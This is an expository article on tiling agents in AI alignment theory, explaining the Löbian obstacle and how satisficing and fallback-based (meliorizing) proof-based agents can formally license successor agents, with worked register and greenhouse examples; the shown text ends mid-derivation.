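# Why agents that demand proof of optimality cannot license successors, while satisficers with fallbacks can

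## Agents that act only on proof, and the limit on trusting a successor's proofs

A proof-based agent is a theoretical decision-maker that takes an action only after finding a formal proof that the action meets its criterion. If the criterion is "good enough" or "no worse than a fallback", the agent can, under stated conditions, prove that building another agent like itself meets the criterion. Nobody has found a comparable proof for the criterion "the best available action". There is an argument for why the known derivations fail in that case, but no theorem shows that such a proof is impossible.

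The subject grew out of work on artificial agents that rewrite their own code. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled self-modification as a kind of construction, since an agent must decide whether to let a new program run both when it rewrites itself and when it builds a second machine. They refined the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. One reason to demand a standard as strict as proof is that small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

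### Criterion, successor, license

The agent reasons within a formal theory T, a set of axioms with mechanical rules of inference. A simple program can check any purported proof in T line by line. T includes at least Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so T can express statements about what it proves. Prov(A) denotes the statement "a proof of A in T exists".

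The *criterion of action* is the condition that an action must provably satisfy. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, adopts a version from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which the condition for an action *a* is "if the agent does *a*, then the goal G comes about". The *target theorem* for *a* is the exact sentence that the agent must find a proof of before it does *a*. The agent searches through proofs in T and may take an action once it finds a proof of that action's target theorem. If it never finds one, it does nothing.

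A *successor* is an agent built by another agent, its parent, or the same agent after it has rewritten its own code. Building a successor is an action, so it has its own target theorem, "if I build this successor, then G comes about". An agent *licenses* a successor by proving this theorem. A design *tiles* if its agents can license successors of essentially the same design, which can license their own successors, and so on.

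### Trusting a successor without predicting it

A parent normally wants a successor because the successor will find actions that the parent would have missed, so it has to approve the successor without knowing what the successor will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (LessWrong, *Deep Blue*). Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not foresee its moves, but they could still expect it to win. As such a program improves, its makers become more sure of the game's result even though they are less sure of the next move.

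A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a patient person could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations with pencil and paper. That is true, so the principle concerns agents with limited time. A parent that could carry out all of its successor's computations before deciding whether to build it would have little use for the successor.

Under the Vingean principle, the parent's proof must justify trusting the successor without predicting its particular actions. Formally, the proof may refer to those actions only through quantifiers such as "every" and "some". The parent may prove "for every action *b*, if the successor does *b*, then the successor has first found a proof about *b*". It can do this by checking that nothing in the successor's code can start the motors without a valid proof. It may not rely on "the successor will do action 17, and action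 17 is safe". *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, states the aim as reliable reasoning about future versions of an agent, even when those versions are far more intelligent than the agent doing the reasoning.

### Löb's theorem and the soundness schema

Suppose that a parent considers a successor with the same theory T and the same goal G. From the successor's code the parent establishes that the successor will take some action, and that it takes an action *b* only if T contains a proof of "if the successor does *b*, then G". The parent can then prove:

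> If I build the successor, then for some *b*, the successor does *b* and Prov(the successor does *b* → G).

(The assumption that the successor acts at all needs some support. Weaver suggests that a slow brute-force method of reaching G might guarantee it, or that the designer could count a fruitless search as an acceptable outcome, which is the role that a harmless null outcome plays in the satisficing designs.)

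The target theorem is shorter: "if I build the successor, then G". To reach it, the parent has to remove the Prov. It has to pass from "T proves that doing *b* brings about G" to "doing *b* brings about G". In general, that step requires the *soundness schema* for T:

> Prov(A) → A, with one instance for each formula A.

A consistent theory T cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema. One instance it cannot prove is Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so if it also proved this instance, it could conclude that no proof of 0 = 1 exists in T. T would then have proved its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot do this if it contains Peano arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

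The logician Martin Löb proved, in answer to a question of Leon Henkin's, that if T proves Prov(A) → A, then T already proves A. By this result, known as Löb's theorem, T can prove an instance of the schema only for a sentence that it can prove without the schema. The limit applies to sentences about useful matters, such as the safety of actions, as well as to false sentences like 0 = 1.

The proof uses four facts about T. If T proves a sentence A, it also proves Prov(A). T can derive Prov(B) from Prov(A → B) and Prov(A). T also proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)). By Gödel's technique of self-reference, for any A there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".

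1. Assume that T proves Prov(A) → A.
2. By the construction of L, T proves L → (Prov(L) → A).
3. T proves that it proves line 2. Carrying provability over the two implications gives Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)).
4. T also proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), so line 3 reduces to Prov(L) → Prov(A).
5. With the assumption in line 1, this becomes Prov(L) → A.
6. Line 5 is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and hence proves Prov(L).
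7. From lines 5 and 6, T proves A.

A theory that assumes that whatever it proves is true could use L to prove any statement A, even a false one.

The same derivation works outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies it to knowledge by reading Prov(A) as "the agent knows A". S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, satisfies every condition once its language admits self-referential sentences. It also has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, so Löb's theorem implies, absurdly, that the agent knows every sentence. Excluding self-referential sentences from the language would avoid this result, but Ahrenbach considers that too restrictive for a logic of human-like reasoners, because people do reason about such sentences and because game theorists' notion of common knowledge (everybody knows a thing, and everybody knows *that*) is already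 self-referential. He concludes that one of the axioms must be dropped.

A consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness schema, so an agent cannot in general trust a successor that uses the same theory. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*. Adding axioms does not remove it. A designer can add the soundness schema for a theory T to T itself, but the result is a new theory, and the added schema covers only proofs in T. The agent still has no grounds to trust proofs that use the new axioms.

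### One proof, or all proofs in advance

Weaver distinguishes a mild form of the obstacle, which a designer can mostly repair, from the form that matters for licensing. In the mild form, an agent M builds an assistant whose only job is to prove theorems in T. The assistant reports that it has proven A, the target theorem for some action. Because M has verified that the assistant works correctly, it can conclude Prov(A), but not A itself. To conclude A, M has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it can already predict the result. M can have the same problem with its own work if it finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long for any machine to write out.

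Weaver's first remedy is to change the rule of action so that whatever M may do after proving A, it may also do after proving Prov(A). M can then act on the particular announcement. This works for both of these cases but leaves gaps. For example, M might prove "A or Prov(A)" without being able to prove either part. Intuitively, either part would justify the action, but the amended rule doesn't permit it because M hasn't proved one of them specifically.

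A second gap is that M may be able to prove that, for every number *n*, T proves A(*n*), but be unable to prove that A(*n*) holds for every *n*. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can close this gap in general. Let A(*n*) be "*n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove "for every *n*, Prov(A(*n*))", that is, that every instance is provable in T, by considering two cases. If *n* does not encode such a proof, a finite computation confirms it, and T can reproduce the computation. If *n* does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(*n*). If T could then infer "for every *n*, A(*n*)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

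To license a successor, the parent has to endorse every conclusion on which the successor might act, before the successor has reached any of them. No proofs exist yet for the parent to retrieve, and it cannot find them itself because, by the Vingean principle, it does not know which actions the successor will consider. Weaver notes that the hard problem reduces to the mild one if the parent forbids the successor to act and lets it only prove theorems for the parent. For a self-modifying machine, this amounts to restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The parent can then rely on the amended rule, but it never hands over control of action, which was the purpose of building a successor.

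### Descending through a hierarchy of theories

The simplest design that lets an agent hand over control gives the successor a slightly weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be a base theory such as Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. Each theory after T₀ proves that the one below it is sound. No theory in the series proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not block the handover.

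An agent that reasons in T₇ can complete the argument that failed before. A successor that acts only on proofs in T₆ will do some *b* for which T₆ proves "if the successor does *b*, then G". T₇ contains the statement that whatever T₆ proves is true, so the parent can infer that this conditional is true and conclude that G comes about. The successor can in turn license an agent that reasons in T₅. An agent that starts at level seven can justify seven rewrites in this way. The last rewrite leaves an agent at level zero, which can still act on its own proofs but cannot use the method again.

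The agent can also prove less mathematics after each step down. A well-known example involves Goodstein sequences, which are sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormous before they fall to zero. Peano arithmetic proves, for any particular starting number, that the sequence reaches zero, but it does not prove that every Goodstein sequence does. T₁ proves the general statement because it can use the soundness of all those separate proofs at once. An agent whose plan depended on the general statement would lose the plan on moving from T₁ to T₀. Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the descent. Logicians can extend the hierarchy past all the finite levels to infinite ones, but a descent from an infinite level still ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from the lowest infinite level already lands on a finite level.

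Other constructions avoid the countdown, but each has drawbacks. One uses an infinitely descending series of theories, each of which implies that the next one's proofs can be trusted. The naive version is inconsistent, because any proof in the first theory can be shifted one place down the series, so the first theory implies that its own proofs can be trusted. A repaired version makes the *n*th theory's trust in the next conditional on *n* not encoding a contradiction in some much stronger theory, such as standard set theory. This allows an endless chain of agents that never fall below a chosen strength, but the first theory then proves that the stronger theory is inconsistent, which mathematicians take to be false. Another design uses a single theory with an unspecified step count, a constant κ whose value the agent cannot determine. While κ is positive, the agent may accept proofs in its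 own theory with κ reduced by one. Every agent in the chain can use the same theory, and the theory has a true interpretation for each finite value of κ. But the guarantee lasts only κ steps, and it is unclear what an agent that believed such a theory would be believing. (The idea is also called model polymorphism. An internal reviewer for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote that it had not yet appeared in peer-reviewed work; according to a reply to that review, it had passed peer review, and Fallenstein and Soares had presented it at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence.) Weaver instead changes the logic by adding a predicate "is assertible", meaning roughly "has a perfect justification". For sentences about assertibility, he drops the rule that every sentence is either true or false, and he leaves out the principle that assertible sentences are true. A theory of this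 kind proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and an agent that may act on assertibility can close the gaps in the amended rule. But the agent can no longer infer that a sentence is true because it is assertible, and to delegate action Weaver has to bring back an unspecified step count, which he admits is nonstandard. Endless chains also risk the procrastination paradox, in which every generation leaves the work to the next.

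These constructions all use only formal proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong argued that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

### Three criteria

The Löbian obstacle arises under any criterion of action, because a proof-based parent always has to get from "the successor has a proof" to "what the successor has proven is true". Comparing how hard different criteria are to pass on therefore requires setting the obstacle aside, for instance by placing the parent one level above its successor in the hierarchy. The parent can then build the successor if the target theorem for doing so follows from the soundness of the successor's proofs. Whether it follows depends on the theorem's form, which differs between criteria.

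Here, a *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any action proven to meet a fixed standard. The goal-seeking agents described so far are satisficers whose standard is "G comes about". The theorem a satisficer must prove to accept an action *a* mentions only *a* and its results. For example, a satisficing delivery planner accepts any route it can prove is under 500 kilometres long, whether or not a shorter one exists. If two routes qualify, it may take either.

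The *meliorizer* accepts any action proven no worse in expected utility than its fallback, which is the action it takes when it has no valid proof for a better one. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If EU(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* and *f* is the fallback, the target theorem is EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*f*). For example, the planner's fallback is its usual route, and it accepts any other route that it can prove is at least as short. In richer settings, the fallback is a *fallback policy*, which assigns a default action to each observation the agent might make.

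A *proof-based maximizer* accepts an action *a* only if it has proved that EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*b*) for every available action *b*, where EU is expected utility. A route planner of this kind must prove that no other route is shorter before it sets out. If an agent can write programs, its available actions include writing any other program within its reach, so the proof must cover every successor it could have built instead.

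If the fallback is among the available actions, any action that passes the maximizer's test also passes the meliorizer's, since the best action is no worse than the fallback. The converse fails because a route no longer than the usual one may still be far from the shortest. The satisficer's test uses a fixed standard, and passing it neither implies nor follows from passing either of the other tests. When every route is longer than 500 kilometres, even the shortest fails the satisficer's test, and when the roads are good, many routes pass it that the other two planners would reject.

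## Accepting any action proven to meet a fixed standard

In their 2013 report, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a satisficer deciding whether to build another satisficer. We can set the Löbian obstacle aside by having the parent reason in T₁ and the successor in T₀. The remaining question is whether a successor that does only what is good enough is itself good enough for the parent to build.

### From the successor's code to the goal

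The successor does an action *b* only after finding a proof in T₀ of "if the successor does *b*, then G". The parent reads the successor's code and reasons as follows.

1. If I build the successor, then for every action *b*, if the successor does *b*, T₀ proves "if the successor does *b*, then G".
2. Whatever T₀ proves is true.
3. So if I build the successor, then for every action *b*, if the successor does *b*, then G.

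Line 1 is a fact about the successor's program, and it is easy to establish if the successor is built from two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes actions, each with a purported proof, and may find them by any method, including guesswork. The verifier checks each proof and starts the motors only if the proof is valid and ends in the target theorem for the proposed action. The parent needs to examine only the verifier and the wiring that stops anything else from controlling the motors, even if the suggester is far more ingenious than the parent. The derivation satisfies the Vingean principle because *b* appears only after the word "every", and no line depends on which action the successor will choose.

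Line 2 is the soundness schema for T₀, which T₁ contains as axioms. If the successor has only a few possible actions, the parent can use one instance of the schema for each. If it has infinitely many, the parent needs a version that covers formulas with a variable: for every *n*, if T₀ proves A(*n*), then A(*n*). LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* likewise describes trust between logical agents as a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

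The parent needs to prove "if I build the successor, then G", but line 3 does not establish this. Line 3 covers every action the successor might take, but a successor that finds no proof takes no action, and then nothing guarantees G. To exclude that case, the parent would have to prove that a suitable proof exists and that the suggester will find it in time. For a hard problem, the parent would have to do much of the work it wanted the successor to do.

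### The null outcome

The solution is to weaken the criterion. Let N stand for the null outcome, the harmless result that follows when an agent finds no proof and does nothing. The successor may now do *b* once it has proved "if the successor does *b*, then G or N". The parent holds its own actions to the same standard. It also needs one new premise, which it has to establish from the successor's code and from what it knows of the surroundings: if the successor takes no action, N follows. The complete derivation is:

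1. If I build the successor, then for every action *b*, if the successor does *b*, T₀ proves "if the successor does *b*, then G or N".
2. By the soundness schema for T₀, if I build the successor, then for every *b*, if the successor does *b*, then G or N.
3. If I build the successor and it takes no action, then N.
4. The successor either takes some action or takes none, so if I build the successor, then G or N.

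Line 4 is exactly the theorem that the parent must prove before it may build the successor.

For example, suppose a machine has two registers, each holding a whole number. The task is to fill them with numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Success gives 20 units of utility, leaving the registers untouched gives 0, and any other setting gives −1000. Here G is "the registers hold a correct pair" and N is "the registers are untouched".

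Suppose the successor's suggester proposes writing 2 and 6. The attached proof shows that the write command puts those numbers in the registers, that 2 + 6 = 8 and that 2 × 6 = 12, so the verifier allows the action. Writing 4 and 4 would give the right sum but a product of 16, and writing 3 and 4 would give the right product but a sum of 7. Either setting would incur a penalty of 1000. The verifier blocks both because a sound theory contains no proof that they succeed.

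The parent can license this successor without solving the problem. It proves that the registers will end up either correct or untouched, so the utility will be 20 or 0 and never −1000. The numbers 2 and 6 appear nowhere in its proof. The proof would keep the same form if the task were much harder, such as finding two factors, each greater than 1, of a given 600-digit number, even if the parent didn't know how to factor it. If the number is prime, no correct pair exists, so the successor never finds a proof and the registers stay as they were. The parent doesn't have to know whether the number is prime, because line 4 covers both cases.

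The proof needs so little information because it shows only that building a successor is safe by the parent's standard, not that the successor will be useful. A box with no moving parts also satisfies "G or N", since it never touches the registers, so a satisficing parent could license it just as readily. Any hope the parent has of reaching G depends on the quality of the suggester, about which the parent has proved nothing.

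Line 3 also limits the argument to settings where the parent can prove that N follows from inaction. Registers meet this condition because they stay unchanged if nobody writes to them. An aircraft does not stay in the air if its autopilot does nothing, so a parent could not license an autopilot this way unless the designer supplied some safer default. Building the successor must not disturb the null outcome either. The register problem meets this requirement because N concerns only the registers, and the parent can build any number of machines without writing to them.

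### Passing the standard on

The weakened criterion must also work when successors build their own successors. Suppose a successor acts on some standard C. By the argument above, its parent can prove that building it achieves "C or N", because C holds if the successor acts and N holds if it does not. If C is G alone, the parent needs the weaker standard "G or N". If C is already "G or N", the parent proves "G or N, or N", which is the same as "G or N". The designer therefore weakens the standard only once, by adding the null outcome, and every later generation can use it unchanged.

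The same four-line argument works for a grandparent that reasons in T₂ and considers building the parent, which reasons in T₁, with each theory replaced by the next stronger one. The grandparent learns from the parent's code that the parent acts only on T₁-proofs of "G or N", and T₂ contains the soundness schema for T₁. The grandparent doesn't need to know whether the parent will write in the registers itself or build a successor to do so, because the parent will build a successor only after proving in T₁ that this leads to G or N.

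It is tempting to weaken the criterion a second time so that it also absorbs the loss of strength, letting every generation use one theory T. Write Safe(*a*) for "if the agent does *a*, then G or N". The obvious attempt is a criterion that refers to itself:

> OK(*a*) holds if Safe(*a*) holds, or if T proves OK(*a*).

This definition is meant to let a parent accept a successor's conclusion without inferring its truth from its provability, but it makes every action acceptable. The second half of the definition lets T prove Prov(OK(*a*)) → OK(*a*), so by Löb's theorem T proves OK(*a*), whatever *a* is. An agent with this criterion could write 4 and 4 in the registers and lose 1000. When Safe(*a*) is false, OK(*a*) amounts to a sentence that asserts its own provability, the kind Henkin asked about.

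A more careful version avoids the self-reference. It allows an action if Safe(*a*) holds, or if T proves Safe(*a*), or if T proves that T proves Safe(*a*), and so on to any finite depth. A successor may prove that *some* depth works for its action without proving which one. The parent then learns only that T proves a suitable depth exists. To satisfy its own criterion, the parent must conclude that one does exist, which again requires the soundness of T.

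A third variant does work if the designer can draw a firm line between the agent and the rest of the world. It divides actions into external ones, such as writing in a register, and internal ones, such as rewriting the agent's code. The agent must prove that an external action achieves the goal. For an internal action, it must prove only that every later action of the rewritten agent will come with a proof that the action meets this same two-part criterion. The agent never has to infer "what the rewritten agent has proved is true" from "the rewritten agent will have a proof", so it can keep its theory. But the line is hard to draw. Plugging in a new processor changes both the agent and the world, and an agent forbidden to make some change to its own code could build an outside device that makes the change for it. For such reasons, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to treat itself as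 part of the world and to judge rewriting and building by one rule.

### What the successor learns after the handover

In the register problem, the successor has all the information it needs from the start. Most successors would have sensors and act on readings their parents never saw. The criterion can allow for this. After a reading *s*, the successor may do *b* only if it has a proof of "if the sensors read *s* and the successor does *b*, then G or N".

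The parent does not know what the sensors will read. It could repeat the argument for every possible reading, but the work grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Ten two-state sensors have 1,024 joint readings, and each additional sensor doubles that number. A human programmer would instead argue in general that the program believes the sensors read *s* only when they do, so whatever it soundly derives from that belief is true of the world.

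To express that argument, the parent has to reason about whether the successor's beliefs are true, including beliefs the successor has yet to acquire. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did this using the full strength of standard set theory, with a special set representing the environment. The parent's reasoning then makes sense only if set theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. If set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that it has a model, so the grandparent needs set theory plus the assumption that it has one, and the great-grandparent needs a still stronger theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff expected that leaving the step count unspecified would remove the need for ever stronger theories here too, but in 2013 nobody had written out the proof.

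### From a goal to an expected utility

Few actions in an uncertain world can be proven to achieve their goal, so a more practical standard would use averages, such as "the expected utility of this action is at least 20". This changes nothing in the register problem, because writing a correct pair is certain to yield a utility of 20. But when the result depends on chance, the derivation fails at a step that doesn't involve Löb's theorem.

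The division into suggester and verifier relies on the monotonicity of ordinary logic, which means that additional premises never invalidate a proof. If T₀ proves that writing 2 and 6 produces a correct pair, no further fact about the world can invalidate that conclusion. At worst, a suggester that conceals information withholds a good proposal, and the successor does nothing and ends in the null outcome.

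Reasoning about probabilities is not monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Suppose a bet pays 50 if a fair coin lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. Before someone sees the coin, the bet has an expected utility of 30 (half of 50 plus half of 10), so it meets the standard. If they then see tails, its expected utility falls to 10 and the bet fails the standard. Both values were correct given what the person knew at the time.

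Now suppose that the suggester has seen the coin and the verifier has not. The suggester proposes the bet only when the coin has landed tails. It attaches a valid proof that a bet with these payoffs on a fair coin has an expected utility of 30, and the verifier accepts every time. The successor wins 10 on tails and gets 0 on heads, when it receives no proposal, so over many tosses it averages 5. If the bet instead gains 2,000 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails, the proof correctly gives an expected utility of 500, but the successor loses 1,000 every time it bets.

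The successor's theorem is about the average over all tosses of the coin, but the parent needs the average over the tosses on which the successor bets, and the suggester selects those. Even a parent that fully and justifiably trusted T₀ could not derive the second average from the first, so moving to a stronger theory doesn't help.

The verifier can treat the suggestion itself as evidence only if it knows under what conditions the suggester makes each proposal. For example, if it knows that the suggester proposes the bet only on tails, it can infer from the proposal that the coin landed tails, and should value the bet at 10. But the design uses an untrusted suggester so that neither the verifier nor the parent has to know this.

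### Observing everything first

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the derivation by forbidding the successor to choose an action until it has observed every relevant variable. The suggester then has no private information to exploit. The successor knows how the coin landed, so it can prove that the bet is worth 50 if the result was heads, and no valid proof puts the bet at 20 or more if it was tails.

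With this rule, the parent can again argue by cases. Whatever values the variables take, the successor will know them when it acts. If it takes an action, it has proved that the action's expected utility *given those values* is at least 20, and the parent can trust the proof. If it takes no action, the null outcome follows. So every case gives either an expected utility of at least 20 or the null outcome, which has the same form as "G or N". This guarantee applies to each case separately but not to the average over all cases, which may be well below 20 if the null outcome is worth 0 and comes up often.

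The repair assumes that someone can list all the variables that matter to the outcome, and that the successor's sensors can read them all before it has to act. That excludes most decisions for which people use expected utility. Nobody can observe whether a house will burn down before deciding whether to insure it, so an agent under this rule could never buy fire insurance. Once the agent has observed all the relevant variables, it has no uncertainty left to average over, so its expected utility equals the utility it will get.

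The formal system cannot record a probability for something the agent has not yet observed. Suppose it set a variable to 0.7 to express a 70 per cent chance of rain, and a sensor later set the same variable to 1 because it was raining. A proof system does not withdraw earlier statements, so both values would stand. The agent could then derive 0.7 = 1, and from that contradiction prove that any action met its standard. The construction therefore leaves each variable blank until the agent observes its value.

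This repair restores the parent's proof, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves had a low opinion of it. They ended their report by acknowledging that nobody understood, even in outline, how an agent that reasons with probabilities should pursue its goals. Demski and colleagues later sketched tiling results for agents that instead maximize expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

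The rule can also leave the successor worse off in the coin example. A successor that never looked at the coin, and whose suggester proposed the bet on every toss, would average 30. A successor that has to look first averages 25, because it takes the bet on heads for 50 but refuses it on tails and gets the null outcome of 0. It refuses on tails, where the bet pays 10, because its criterion compares the bet with the fixed figure of 20 and not with the 0 it gets by doing nothing.

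## Accepting any action proven no worse than a fallback

A meliorizer whose fallback is to do nothing would take the bet on tails, because winning 10 is better than getting 0. It compares each action with what its fallback would achieve in the same situation, so its standard rises and falls with its prospects. The fallback also replaces the null outcome, and it need not be inaction. If doing nothing would crash the aircraft, an autopilot's fallback can be to hold the wings level and maintain altitude. Fallenstein and Soares showed in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) that, under stated conditions, a meliorizer can license a successor of the same kind.

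### One observation and one action

In their model, the agent makes one observation *o* and then takes one action *a*, each from a finite list. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation. An action includes both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the state in which it leaves its own program, so rewriting the program or leaving it alone is an action like any other. This follows Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treat an agent as part of its environment. Most formal models place the agent outside the environment and let it send commands in.

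EU(*o*, *a*) is the expected utility of taking action *a* after observing *o*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has a set-theoretic definition of this function, which contains nearly everything it knows about its environment. The agent never has to calculate the function's value for a particular case, because it acts on proofs of inequalities. Fallenstein and Soares grant that formal logic is poorly suited to reasoning about physical surroundings, but they consider it a natural tool for reasoning about a program's source code, which is what a parent mostly has to do.

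After the observation, the suggester returns either an error or an action *a* with a purported proof, in the theory T, of the target theorem, where *f*(*o*) is the fallback policy's action for *o*:

> EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*))

The agent takes *a* if the proof is valid, and *f*(*o*) if the proof is invalid or the suggester returns an error. So if T proves only truths, the agent always does at least as well as its fallback. Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, had asked for systems that are "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". In this design, "not destructive" depends on a harmless fallback and a strict verifier, while "beneficial" depends on the suggester.

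The model also avoids the earlier problem in which the suggester had access to the result of the coin flip but the verifier did not. Here the suggester is a deterministic program whose only input is *o*. If the suggester has the result, the result is part of *o*, and the target theorem is about the value of the bet given that result. The agent does not have to observe everything relevant, because EU(*o*, *a*) averages over whatever *o* does not determine. A meliorizer can therefore insure a house without knowing whether it will burn down.

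### What the parent has to prove

Suppose the parent has observed *o* and is considering an action *a* that installs a successor. The successor will observe *o*′ and then follow a policy π′. The successor has a suggester, a verifier that accepts proofs in a theory T′, and a fallback policy *f*′. EU′(*o*′, *a*′) is the expected utility if the successor observes *o*′ and takes action *a*′.

The successor might never get to observe and act. A power surge could destroy the machine, or someone could overwrite its program. Fallenstein and Soares describe this as a breakdown of the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's idea that the mind is separate from the physical world. Let P(break) be the probability of such a breakdown and V the expected utility if it happens.

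The parent must be able to prove three statements in its own theory T. The *value condition* expresses the value of the parent's action through the successor's policy:

> EU(*o*, *a*) = P(break) · V + Σ P(*o*′) · EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′))

The sum runs over all the observations the successor might make. The equation holds if action *a* puts a successor with policy π′ in place.

The *fallback condition* requires the successor's fallback to be at least as good as the parent's:

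> P(break) · V + Σ P(*o*′) · EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*))

The left side is the value of building the successor if the successor always took its fallback action, whether or not it actually will. A parent may be able to prove this because *f*′ is a fixed program it can inspect.

The *soundness condition* is the version of T′'s soundness schema that covers formulas with a variable. The parent meets this condition if, for example, T is one level above T′ in the hierarchy of theories.

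### Deriving the target theorem

The parent then argues as follows, entirely within T.

1. By inspection of the successor's code, for every observation *o*′, either π′(*o*′) is the fallback action *f*′(*o*′), or T′ proves EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)) ≥ EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)).
2. If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides of that inequality are equal, so the inequality holds.
3. If T′ proves the inequality, the soundness condition makes it true.
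4. So for every *o*′, EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)) ≥ EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)).
5. Multiply each of these inequalities by P(*o*′), add them up, and add P(break) · V to both sides. The result is P(break) · V + Σ P(*o*′) · EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)) ≥ P(break) · V + Σ P(*o*′) · EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)).
6. By the value condition, the left side of line 5 equals EU(*o*, *a*). By the fallback condition, the right side is at least EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)). So EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)).

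Line 6 is the target theorem, so the parent may build the successor. Human designers would use much the same argument to justify the suggester-verifier design, and Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to reason this way too.

Like the satisficer's derivation, this one satisfies the Vingean principle because the successor's choice π′(*o*′) appears only in statements about every *o*′. The one-variable version of the schema is enough in line 3 because the lists of observations and actions are finite, so a single number can encode each pair of an observation and an action.

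If the successor's search fails, it takes its fallback action. The fallback condition already covers that action's value, so this case needs no special treatment. The successor also applies the same standard to building a successor of its own, which it does only after proving that this is no worse than *f*′(*o*′). The guaranteed level therefore never falls, on average, from one generation to the next.

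### A greenhouse controller

Suppose a controller heats a greenhouse, and its fallback is to hold the heating at one fixed setting, which is worth 0.5. It considers installing a new controller with an outdoor thermometer. The new controller's fallback is to use one fixed setting on mild nights and another on cold nights. The installation has a 0.1 chance of failing, which would leave the heating off. The new controller's suggester would find a better heating schedule for mild nights, but the parent controller does not know this.

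| After installation | Probability | Value of the successor's fallback | Value of what the successor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mild night | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cold night | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Neither controller acts in a breakdown, so both columns show 0.2. The parent can calculate the floor from the fallback values: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.52. This is more than 0.5, so the fallback condition holds and the parent may install the new controller. Installing it is actually worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.67, but the parent doesn't need to know this figure or the schedule that accounts for it. If the suggester never found anything, the installation would still be worth 0.52 and the parent's proof would be the same.

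The proof needs the thermometer because it makes the new fallback better on mild nights. If the fallback had been worth only 0.5 on both kinds of night, the floor would have been 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.47, and the parent could not have used this derivation. The successor's good schedule would still have brought the true value to 0.67, but the parent has no proof that the successor will find it. An improvement in the fallback, or some other gain that the parent can prove in advance, must offset any risk or loss from building the successor.

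### Successors in a causal graph

The value condition is an assumption about the environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes one kind of environment that satisfies it. A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for direct influences. An agent is a node A, with an arrow coming in from an observation node O and arrows going out to the nodes it affects. Its program is the function that turns the value of O into an action. The expression do(A := *a*) means that A is set to *a* by outside intervention, as in an experiment, to isolate what follows from the action itself.

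The agent can build a successor if one of the nodes it affects is another agent node, A′, with its own observation node O′. In place of the value condition, Soares requires the parent to prove a fact about the graph:

> P(A′ = π′(O′) | O = *o*, do(A := *a*)) = 1

That is, if the parent observes *o* and takes action *a*, the node A′ is certain to behave as the program π′ prescribes. The expected utility of *a* is then the expected utility of what π′ does, averaged over the successor's possible observations. The rest of the derivation is the same as before and requires the same fallback and soundness conditions.

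Soares also loosens what counts as the same kind of agent. The parent only has to prove that, whatever the successor observes, it will take either its fallback action or an action that T′ proves is no worse than the fallback. The successor therefore doesn't have to contain a copy of its parent's code, and could have a completely different internal layout.

Certainty about A′ is a heavy demand. Cosmic rays could corrupt the new program, parts could fail, or another agent could be trying to control the same node. Soares therefore replaces the demand for certainty with a fallback condition that takes failure into account:

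> P(failure) · E(U | failure) + P(success) · E(U | the successor uses *f*′) ≥ E(U | the parent uses *f*)

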